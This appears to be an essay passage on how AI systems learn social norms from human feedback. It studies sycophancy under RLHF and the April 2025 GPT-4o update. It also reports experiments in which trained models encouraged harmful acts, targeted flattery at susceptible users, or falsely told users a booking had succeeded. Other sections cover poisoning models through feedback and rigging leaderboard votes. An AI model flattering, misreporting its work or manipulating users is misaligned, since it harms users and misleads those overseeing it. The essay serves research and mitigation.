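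In the comments, one reader replied that alignment doesn't require choosing a single detailed ethical system, because people agree on a broad core of values, for example that human extinction would be very bad and that fairness is desirable. An AI that kept to this core, and was otherwise honest, law-abiding and helpful, would leave people free to disagree about the rest. The author largely agreed, but pointed out that widely shared values are still particular values that exclude others.

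Such a core would make a better outer bound than a global average, because a large community couldn't shift it by supplying more data. It would leave many details unsettled, since people who all value fairness can disagree about what is fair. The author also suspects that many supposedly universal rules apply only within a group, so that "thou shalt not steal" means not stealing from fellow members.

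### People who belong to several communities

A system that had learned every community's norms could still apply the wrong ones, because the same person may belong to an office, a profession, a congregation and a football club, each with its own norms.

Lin and Wei tested whether models could identify a community from a question, several replies and each reply's share of support. GPT-4o chose the right community 84 per cent of the time. But it kept 92 per cent of that accuracy when the researchers removed the support figures, so it was mostly recognising topics and wording. Those cues wouldn't help to distinguish two offices that write about the same contracts and differ only in how they use titles.

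The study also treats each person as an intersection of communities. A model trained on its community data predicted individuals' survey answers better than a model given only their demographic details. The most useful identity depended on the subject. Religion mattered for questions about citizenship, for example, and social status for questions about the role of government. Profiles that combined all the identities worked best.

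With manners, the situation often matters more than the person's background. When the employee writes to a client, the customs of the football club are irrelevant, but those of the client's firm may matter even though the employee doesn't belong to it. If the system is unsure, it can compare the harm each mistake would do. Suppose writing "Ruth" to a client who expects a title does five times as much harm as writing "Dr Keller" to a client who expects a first name. The system should then use the title whenever there is more than a one in six chance that the client expects it. When a mistake could do serious harm, the system should probably ask.

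A system can also learn from the conversation itself, without changing its weights. Because models often copy members' quirks as well as a group's norms, Wynn and colleagues suggest designing systems to test whether the group would still have penalised a message if it had lacked a particular behaviour. They also caution that an agent that blends in easily could deceive or manipulate an online group.

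### Norms for people and norms for AI agents

People may also expect different behaviour from an AI agent than from the person it acts for. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) tested this in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, using Krupka and Weber's method, which pays participants for matching the most common rating. In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated 11 ways of dividing £10 between a decider and a recipient who had no say. Some participants read that a person made the decision, and others read that the person had delegated it to a language model.

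Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice. But participants judged 8 of the 11 splits, including the equal one, less appropriate when the AI made them. The equal split's rating was about 0.2 points lower on a scale from −1 to 1, a little under a third of the distance between "somewhat" and "very" appropriate.

In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated decisions to reject an offer, which left both sides with nothing. They found rejection about as appropriate from an AI as from a person, so they didn't seem to mind an AI enforcing fairness. They also found rejecting a generous offer more acceptable when the offer came from an AI than from a person, perhaps because the AI was giving away someone else's money.

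These were one-off games in two Western countries, and the participants judged behaviour without playing. Niszczota and Antoniou acknowledge that an earlier experiment, which observed people's actual behaviour, found that people were less likely to reject generous offers from an AI. The results also may not apply to everyday manners.

Still, a system that learned only from how people judge one another would choose the right split in the first experiment but overestimate how well people would receive it. Pretraining text mostly describes how people behave, while reactions to chatbots show what people accept from a machine. A developer could combine the two through partial pooling, starting from the norms for people and giving reactions to AI agents more weight as they accumulate. An assistant might then learn that the staff who say "Ruth" in the kitchen would prefer the assistant to say "Dr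 Keller" everywhere.

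## When people reward what pleases them

Users' ratings are a poor guide to norms when a chatbot is judging the users' own behaviour. Suppose an employee says "Ruth" in front of a client, a colleague corrects them, and the employee snaps at the colleague. The employee later describes the quarrel to a chatbot and asks who was in the wrong. The chatbot could reply that the colleague was petty, or that the colleague was following the office's custom and deserves an apology. The employee will probably prefer the first answer, and nobody else can rate the chatbot's reply.

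The norm against snapping at people protects the colleague, but neither the colleague nor the other people in the meeting see the chatbot's reply. Those other people could have frowned at the employee on the spot, and most of them had nothing to gain by taking the employee's side. Disapproval from bystanders like these is good evidence of a norm because it doesn't depend on who benefits. The chatbot's reply is rated by the employee, who has the strongest reason to excuse the snapping.

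Training on these ratings can lead to sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear even when it's untrue or against their interests. Agreement alone isn't sycophantic. If the colleague really had been rude, the chatbot would be right to say so.

### How training amplifies a slight preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns a bias in ratings into a habit. In the simplest case, all answers that agree with the user get one reward and all answers that correct the user get another. Training then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

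new odds = old odds × exp(gap / β)

Suppose the starting model agrees with a mistaken user 30 per cent of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60 per cent of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives agreeing a reward about 0.41 higher than correcting the user. If β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.5, the trained model agrees 49 per cent of the time. If β is 0.1, it agrees 96 per cent of the time.

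Training can't amplify agreement with users' mistakes if the starting model never agrees with them. A model that always names the right capital city is therefore fairly safe from learning to endorse a wrong one. The risk is greater with a quarrel between colleagues, which rarely has such a clear answer.

The researchers measured how common the bias is using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model generate 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest.

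Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes contribute to this bias, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. The researchers conjectured this but did not test it.

### Whose votes favour agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence on the rater's position. They graded how strongly responses in three public datasets validated the user's claims. The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

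| Dataset | Who chose the response | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers judging as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a study of diverse values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Chatbot Arena's users strongly favoured responses that validated invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured them. People may be more lenient when they rate answers to their own questions, but the datasets also contain different questions and responses, which could explain the difference instead.

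The overall preference for agreement was also weak. In about half of Chatbot Arena's comparisons, both responses were equally agreeable. Users there favoured agreement by 14.2 points when a factual claim was valid, which is harmless.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

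OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and introduced fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Giving user feedback more weight can turn a penalty for flattery into a reward. Suppose the main signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and user feedback adds 2. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the answer loses 0.4 points overall. If the main signal's weight falls to 60 per cent, the answer gains 0.2 points, even though the score from each signal is the same as before.

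OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't isolate one cause, so the episode doesn't show what effect the thumbs-up data would have had alone. Meta's experiment with hearts varied only one signal, but it didn't focus on sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive reactions. The user trial had the same weakness as the new reward. It relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a flattering model would do well if users liked being flattered.

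By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if user trials looked good.

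### One user's approval and a community's verdict

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 language models with human judgments. Some of these judgments came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other users judge who was in the wrong. Those users are bystanders, and their verdict roughly measures a norm, at least among people who use the forum.

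The researchers selected 2,000 posts in which the community had found the poster at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them. This figure is hard to interpret alone. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the models had to choose between two verdicts, so choosing at random would also have favoured the poster about half the time.

Responses to 3,027 requests for general advice provide stronger evidence of a bias towards the user. Human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average was 48 per cent higher. Across the paper's datasets, models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

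These figures seem to be differences in percentage points. The news site The Decoder reads the paper's chart this way and reports gaps of 38 to 55 points between individual models and the human advisers. If so, the models endorsed about 87 per cent of the actions, more than twice the human rate. The calculation covers only responses that explicitly took a side, and the median model gave just 885 of these.

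The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in a dispute and read an answer that either took their side or agreed with the community's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to either justify or condemn their actions.

| Effect of the sycophantic answers | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
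|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. Neither a friendlier tone nor the belief that a person had written the answer detectably changed how they judged the dispute.

There was no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from the critical answers making people more willing to apologise. The forum's verdicts may also reflect American norms that don't apply elsewhere.

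Still, the imagined disputes show how one user's approval can conflict with a population's norm. The community judged the behaviour, while each participant imagined having behaved that way and rated an answer about it. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn to favour answers that contradict the community's judgment.

Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the bias toward answers that please the rater. In an office of 50 people, everyone might disapprove of snapping at a colleague, yet each might give a thumbs-up to an answer that excused their own outburst. The developer would then have 50 positive ratings for excusing behavior that the whole office disapproves of.

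### Learning which users to flatter

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what could happen if developers trained models directly on users' ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models that played the users.

In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. The model learned to give this encouragement within a few rounds of training. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

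The researchers then reduced the share of therapy users who rewarded encouragement to 2 per cent. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage them, but gave the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. A system can learn to flatter only the people who reward flattery in the same way that it can learn to say "Dr Keller" only in formal offices.

Attempts to prevent the harmful behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it led the model being trained to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them.

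The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment can't show how often real people reward harmful answers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers some evidence from 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in December 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could have distorted their beliefs, values or actions. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, most commonly because Claude validated what the user already believed.

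Some users regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. A typical complaint was "it wasn't me". The study shows that real users sometimes approve of answers that may harm them, but it doesn't show that training on ratings caused these answers.

### How newer models score

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. The models agreed inappropriately in 0.18 to 47.88 per cent of cases. This range suggests that developers can largely avoid this kind of sycophancy, at least on this test. The messages were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't apply to ordinary conversations.

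Placing a short profile of the user before the message raised the average rate at which models gave in by 7 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The models also gave in more often to users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement (34 per cent) than to those who seemed most open to it (14 per cent).

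In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini answered 59.6 per cent of questions correctly when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Instructions to put accuracy before agreement raised this to 81.9 per cent. But when about 400 people used different versions to discuss policy or improve an email, they rated the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. The quality of their final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

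Versions told to flatter people got no better ratings than the default version. Users may therefore dislike disagreement more than they enjoy extra praise, although the default was already fairly agreeable. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

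A chatbot can also favour the user without saying anything false. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined 10,019 conversations about decisions and found that chatbots gave more reasons for the option the user already preferred. If the employee seems reluctant to apologise, for example, a chatbot might mention only the reasons not to.

### Delayed ratings

One remedy is to ask for a rating after the user has seen the consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a chatbot that helped simulated shoppers choose between three products. A shopper scored −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying a suitable one cheaply.

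When the shoppers rated the chatbot right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while their average score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the researchers instead showed the shoppers a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating, both satisfaction and the score rose. The chatbot trained this way also did better in a study with human participants.

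The method works because a false promise doesn't improve the simulated outcome. A developer could similarly ask an employee to rate a drafted email after the client has replied.

Delay helps less if the user never discovers the mistake. An employee who follows flattering advice and doesn't apologise may notice the colleague has become distant and blame the colleague. In the Claude conversations, most users who had acted on distorted beliefs continued to believe them.

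### Ratings from third parties

Developers can also ask people who have no part in the dispute. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about an outside annotator, so it can't exploit that person's particular weaknesses as it can a user's. An outsider is also less likely to excuse the employee's behaviour out of self-interest.

Outsiders can still favour supportive answers or share the user's mistake. They also depend on the user's account of what happened, so an annotator may read only that someone "made a fuss about a name" when the colleagues in the meeting heard the employee snap.

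None of these studies isolates the effect of the rater's role in the dispute. A direct test would compare ratings of the same answers from the person who asked, the other party and several uninvolved people.

Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't guarantee neutrality. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting users' factual errors. After training with instructions that emphasised these values, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases, compared with 36.9 per cent after training with instructions that emphasised the opposite values. The effect was small but went in the same direction for all 20 values.

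### A separate reward for honesty

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever a response agrees with a user's false belief. In the earlier example, subtracting 0.41 would cancel the advantage of agreeing, and the model would go back to agreeing with mistaken users 30 per cent of the time. They prove that the right deduction stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the other effects of training as little as possible. The deduction doesn't remove the sycophancy the model started with.

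They did not train a model with this correction, but they cite an experiment in which a similar deduction reduced sycophancy when a system chose the best of several responses.

To apply the deduction, the developer needs a way to identify false beliefs. This is relatively easy when a user gets a capital city wrong. But when the employee believes that snapping at the colleague was justified, the developer first needs to know the very norm the system is supposed to be learning. Judgments from uninvolved people could supply that knowledge, so the two remedies would probably work best together.

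### Tests before release

A sycophancy test might have caught the GPT-4o problem, but general tests can miss flattery aimed at a few people. When only 2 per cent of Williams and colleagues' simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the trained model's scores on standard sycophancy tests were no worse than before training. Adding safety examples made models look better on tests but not much safer for the susceptible users.

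Developers could put the same question to a model with different user profiles and check whether its judgment changes. They could also describe a dispute to it from each side. Naveed and Fain did this with pairs of Reddit posts and counted how often a model told both parties that they were not at fault. This test can reveal flattery even if the developer hasn't decided who was right. If a chatbot tells an employee that a colleague was petty and tells the colleague that the employee was rude, it is probably siding with whoever asks.

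## When teachers are uninformed, careless or hostile

A user who rewards flattery is still reporting a real reaction. Other teachers approve of work they can't judge, rate answers they haven't read, or want the system to learn the wrong thing. Examples in Dr Keller's office might be an employee who approves an email but never finds out how the client took it, a temporary worker who ticks boxes to finish a survey, and colleagues who falsely insist that Dr Keller likes to be called "Madam Director".

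### Learning from customers every night

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a small language model keeps learning as it works and nobody checks its work. The model attempted 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts were good enough to become lessons, and the system trained an adapter on those lessons overnight. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulated lives, some a year long.

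Most of the experiments took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model had to find and buy a product that matched a request. The table gives average test scores out of 100 after 14 days, with users who reacted plainly to the result. The separate reader's score comes from a second experiment with the same kind of user.

| Judge | Basis for its decision | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
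| True outcome | How well the purchase matched the request | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The user's reaction, read without error | 42 |
| Separate reader | The user's request and reaction | 40 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The model, with the user's words | Its own steps, its purchase and the reaction | 23 |
| No learning | – | 14 |

The models that judged themselves learned quickly and then lost most of their gains. Five that also received input from the user continued for a year and finished with an average score of 5. The separate reader was a second small model with fixed weights, so the shopping model couldn't influence how it was judged.

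### Polite users who give up

Kongsilp then made the users react more realistically. Some gave up politely, replied vaguely or moved on without a comment. One shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, and the shopper's reply began, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" A revised version of the reader gave this reaction its top score, so the model learned from the failed attempt as if it had succeeded. Three of the five lives learned from between one and three such replies on the first night, scored between 0 and 3 the next day, and never recovered.

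These shoppers knew they had no shoes, but they were following a norm of thanking people for their effort, and the reader mistook their politeness for satisfaction with the result. Any system that learns norms from reactions faces this problem, because norms also govern how people react. An employee may thank the assistant for drafting an email to a client and then rewrite it.

A third version of the reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and ignored the reaction if not. It misclassified 1.0 per cent of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8 per cent for the second version. Four of its five lives stayed close to the true-outcome lives for two weeks, but the fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up.

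But clear verdicts were rare, so the model got about two lessons a day, a tenth of what the true outcome provided. The four surviving lives scored between 53 and 60 points on day 14 but only between 9 and 22 on day 60, although at most 10 per cent of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp could not explain this decline.

### Customers who cannot see the result

The shoppers could see what the model had bought. But in a second benchmark, τ²-bench, the model handled customer-service requests, and success depended on a database that the customer never saw. One customer asked the model to cancel all their upcoming flights and replied "C'est parfait" even though the model had failed to complete the task.

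The third version of the reader correctly recognised such thanks as sincere, but 80 per cent of the lessons it accepted were failures that customers had thanked the model for. After 30 days, the larger of the two models tested completed 4 per cent of the test tasks, down from 23 per cent.

Uninformed customers explain only part of that fall, because models trained on true outcomes also declined, to 13 per cent. Most of their lessons came from airline tasks, which may have narrowed their skills. Each group had only three lives, so the gap between 4 and 13 per cent could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on the airline tasks, where the models trained on true outcomes finished at 35 per cent and those trained on customers' reactions at 2 per cent.

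Better reading of reactions can't supply information that the user never had, such as how a client took an email.

### How much the bad lessons explain

Across 97 two-week lives in WebShop, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons usually ended with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed mostly fails and then learns from those failures. The link was weak among models that judged themselves.

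The first night is a fairer test because every life started at about the same level. Of the 20 lives with a separate reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

The models had 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which is tiny by commercial standards, and all the users were simulated. In WebShop, the models mostly learned to complete a purchase, so a collapse meant that they stopped buying. A single thank-you is unlikely to cause a collapse in a large chatbot trained on millions of reactions. But a larger reader wouldn't necessarily solve the problem of politeness. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the third reader's training data classed about half of the politely unhappy reactions and half of the sarcastic ones as approval,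 even though it had written them itself.

### Raters with no opinion to report

Paid raters may also be uninformed in the sense that they have no view on what they are asked to rate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points, and attributed 57 per cent of them to the lack of any real opinion. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

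In a separate set of harm ratings, leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters scored content about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. This may be because ratings that don't reflect any opinion average out near the middle of the scale, which would make harmful content look milder.

The pattern persisted among raters who passed attention checks, so inattention doesn't fully explain it. It is also unclear whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model. Still, someone who has never worked with clients will give a rating for "Ruth" if the task requires one, and that rating looks the same in the data as an informed one.

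### Raters who click at random or use AI

Some raters don't try to answer. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, describes a programme that the data-labelling company Scale AI ran to train Google's systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded it with gibberish, false information and AI-generated reasoning, and many were paid anyway.

More recent studies mostly measure how often paid participants let an AI write their answers. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded their typing and pasting. Estimated AI use ranged from under 10 per cent on the recruitment platform Prolific to over 80 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but also lowered the quality of the answers.

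Other estimates vary with the method. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants and found that about 9 per cent had probably outsourced their answers. When researchers asked around 800 Prolific users, nearly a third admitted to using AI in some of their survey work, according to Stanford GSB. Both figures can be right, because someone who sometimes uses AI may not use it in a particular study. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports obvious signs of AI, such as the sentence "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", in up to 45 per cent of one laboratory's submissions.

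*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers, and 38 had used crowdsourcing to train machine learning models. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

All these studies concern written answers. A preference rating is usually a single click, with no writing style to reveal AI use, so the rate of AI use among preference raters could be higher or lower. Checks that reward good work may not help, because in the keystroke study the people who outsourced their answers outperformed the others.

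### How AI answers create false agreement

Random clicks and AI answers damage a learned norm differently. Suppose 60 per cent of the people in a firm think it is acceptable to call someone "Ruth" in front of clients, and a developer asks a large number of them. If half the raters click at random, about 55 per cent of the ratings will favour "Ruth" (half of 60 plus half of 50). The developer will underestimate support for the norm but still identify the majority view correctly.

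Now suppose that half the raters instead ask a chatbot, which always recommends titles. Only 30 per cent of the ratings will favour "Ruth", so the developer learns the opposite of the firm's norm. Five raters from this mixed pool would all agree about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 9 per cent for five honest raters. A developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality would therefore trust the mixed pool's ratings more.

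*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes AI answers as cheap signals because they take little effort to obtain and correlate strongly with one another. Two raters who consult similar chatbots will often agree even if neither has thought about the question.

The same thing happens when raters use AI suggestions openly. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label the themes in excerpts from community discussions. When the interface had already highlighted a model's suggestions, full agreement among five raters rose from 8 to 38 per cent. One theme, basing decisions about vaccination on data, went from 4 appearances to 19 when raters saw the suggestions as text. Raters with suggestions felt more confident, but they failed basic comprehension checks about as often as those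 without.

The model also looked better when people had seen its suggestions. Its score for matching their labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.79, compared with 0.47 when people had worked alone. A developer could therefore conclude that a model understands a community's norms even though the judgments it was tested against came partly from the model itself.

Survey answers written by AI may also lack small signs of disapproval. Xu, who worked on the study of Prolific users, told Stanford GSB that people's survey answers usually contain "some amount of snark". A sarcastic remark is a mild sanction, and a chatbot's fluent, friendly answer would leave it out.

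### Tay and BlenderBot 3

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known case of hostile teaching. After the chatbot became abusive within hours of its release on Twitter in 2016, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cited Tay as a warning when Meta released its own chatbot to American adults and invited them to rate its messages. Users who pressed thumbs-down could choose a reason, such as "Rude / Inappropriate".

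Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that about 30 per cent of these users tried to provoke the chatbot or sent it toxic messages. Users marked 2,272 of the chatbot's messages as inappropriate, but independent raters considered 45.8 per cent of them good.

Hostility explains little of this disagreement. The raters approved of 50 per cent of the flagged messages in adversarial conversations and 44 per cent in ordinary ones. Some users may have pressed the wrong option, or had norms that the raters didn't share. Even so, the users' feedback, combined with the raters' judgments, helped Meta train a new version whose messages raters considered good 94.4 per cent of the time, up from 85.3 per cent.

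*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), a related study from Meta, measured how false feedback affected a system that learned to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. The system was trained on labels from helpers and from trolls who gave false ones. With helpers alone, its error rate was 4 per cent. When half the teachers were trolls, the rate rose to 31 per cent. Trolls who only mislabelled unsafe messages as safe raised it to 21 per cent. The best filter, which considered each teacher's whole record, cut the error rate from 31 per cent to 12 per cent.

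### What a few accounts can change

Trolls are unlikely to make up half of a large service's users, but a much smaller group may be enough to corrupt what a model learns from feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user who could only write prompts and rate answers could change what a model told everyone after its next round of training. A few hundred interactions were enough to make it repeat invented facts and false financial news or write insecure code. Its general abilities barely changed, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

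The researchers tested models with about 7 billion parameters, not a commercial service, where one person's ratings would normally be a tiny share of the data. That small share may offer less protection than it seems to. Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of malicious examples matters more than their proportion.

Public rankings are vulnerable as well. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer and fitting the votes with the Bradley-Terry formula. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of new votes, less than 0.1 per cent of the total, could raise a model's rank. A second simulation study, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), also examines how many hostile votes are needed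 to shift a model's position. A small number of votes can reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores, and the same can happen when an AI system learns from votes which of two almost equally popular forms of address people prefer.

### Why norms are more exposed than facts

If users teach a chatbot that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the developer can look up the right answer. But the best evidence about whether it is acceptable to call someone "Ruth" in front of clients comes from the same people whose ratings are in doubt. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with preference data. Raters have different preferences, so there is no correct label to check them against. A dissenting vote may come from a troll or from someone whose office has a different custom.

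Norms about rare situations also depend on very few votes. If n honest people vote and a share p of them support the majority's view, the number of false votes needed to overturn it is:

n × (2p − 1) + 1

Suppose 70 per cent of honest voters prefer "Dr Keller". With 100,000 honest votes, an attacker would need 40,001 false votes to reverse the result. With ten honest votes, five false ones would be enough. Ten is a realistic number because users rarely react to any particular norm. An attacker can also bring up the situation on purpose, while honest users come across it by chance.

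A reward model learns from similar situations as well as from the votes on a given case, so the other feedback may outweigh five false votes. But the false votes may also affect how the model scores other situations.

Pretraining partly protects norms that people often write about, because a handful of false ratings would have to outweigh a great many examples. False feedback can therefore do the most harm to local, unwritten norms like the one in Dr Keller's office.

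## Estimating which feedback to trust

A developer who can't look up whether it is acceptable to use a first name like "Ruth" in front of clients has to estimate from the ratings which raters to trust. Most methods compare raters with one another, which works well against scattered mistakes but can also make people who follow a different norm look careless.

### Majority voting

The simplest method is to ask several people and take the majority's answer. Suppose five raters each have a 70 per cent chance of judging correctly whether an email would offend an office. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three are right is:

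10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If 25 raters are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their errors independently, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if all the raters share a blind spot, perhaps because none of them has ever worked with clients, they are right or wrong together. The majority is then right only 70 per cent of the time, however many raters the developer asks.

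Majority voting also counts careful and careless raters equally. If the developer knew each rater's accuracy p, and mistakes were independent and equally likely in both directions, the best weight for each vote would be log(p / (1 − p)). A rater who is right 90 per cent of the time would get a weight of 2.2 and one who is right 60 per cent of the time would get 0.4, so one rater of the first kind would outweigh five of the second.

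### The Dawid-Skene method

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate raters' accuracy without knowing any correct answers. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), their aim was to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers. The method has four steps:

1. Guess the correct label for each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as correct and calculate each rater's error rates.
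3. Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results barely change.

The full method treats each label as a probability. It also gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each possible answer for each correct label (*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, 2024). The matrix shows whether a rater is too strict or too lenient.

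Suppose five people judge whether ten emails are acceptable. Cara agrees with the majority on nine emails, Ana and Ben on seven each, and Dev and Eve on five each. Under the simple weights above, Cara gets a weight of 2.2, Ana and Ben get about 0.85 each, and Dev and Eve get zero. The other four outvoted Cara on one email, but their combined weight is only 1.7, so the second round adopts Cara's answer. Cara now agrees with all ten labels, so the next round would treat Cara's ratings as always correct. Ten emails are too few to justify that much trust, so the method needs many ratings from each person.

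It also assumes that, once the correct label is known, one rater's answer doesn't help predict another's. Raters who all consult the same chatbot violate this assumption, and the method can overestimate their accuracy because they agree.

### When a different norm looks like error

The method's other assumption, that each item has a single correct label, is a more serious problem for norms. Suppose eight raters come from informal offices and two from formal ones. The two groups agree about rudeness but disagree about every email that uses a first name, and these emails make up 40 per cent of the total. If the method adopts the informal offices' labels, it will estimate that the formal raters are wrong 40 per cent of the time. Their weights fall to 0.4 each, while informal raters who match the labels 95 per cent of the time get 2.9. The formal raters' share of the total weight drops from 20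 per cent to about 3 per cent, even on questions of rudeness, where they are as reliable as the informal raters.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tested for this problem with 150 simulated raters, 80 per cent in a majority group and 20 per cent in a minority. Majority voting, Dawid-Skene and a related method called MACE all recovered the majority's labels well. But the more often the groups disagreed, the less accurately these methods recovered the minority's labels.

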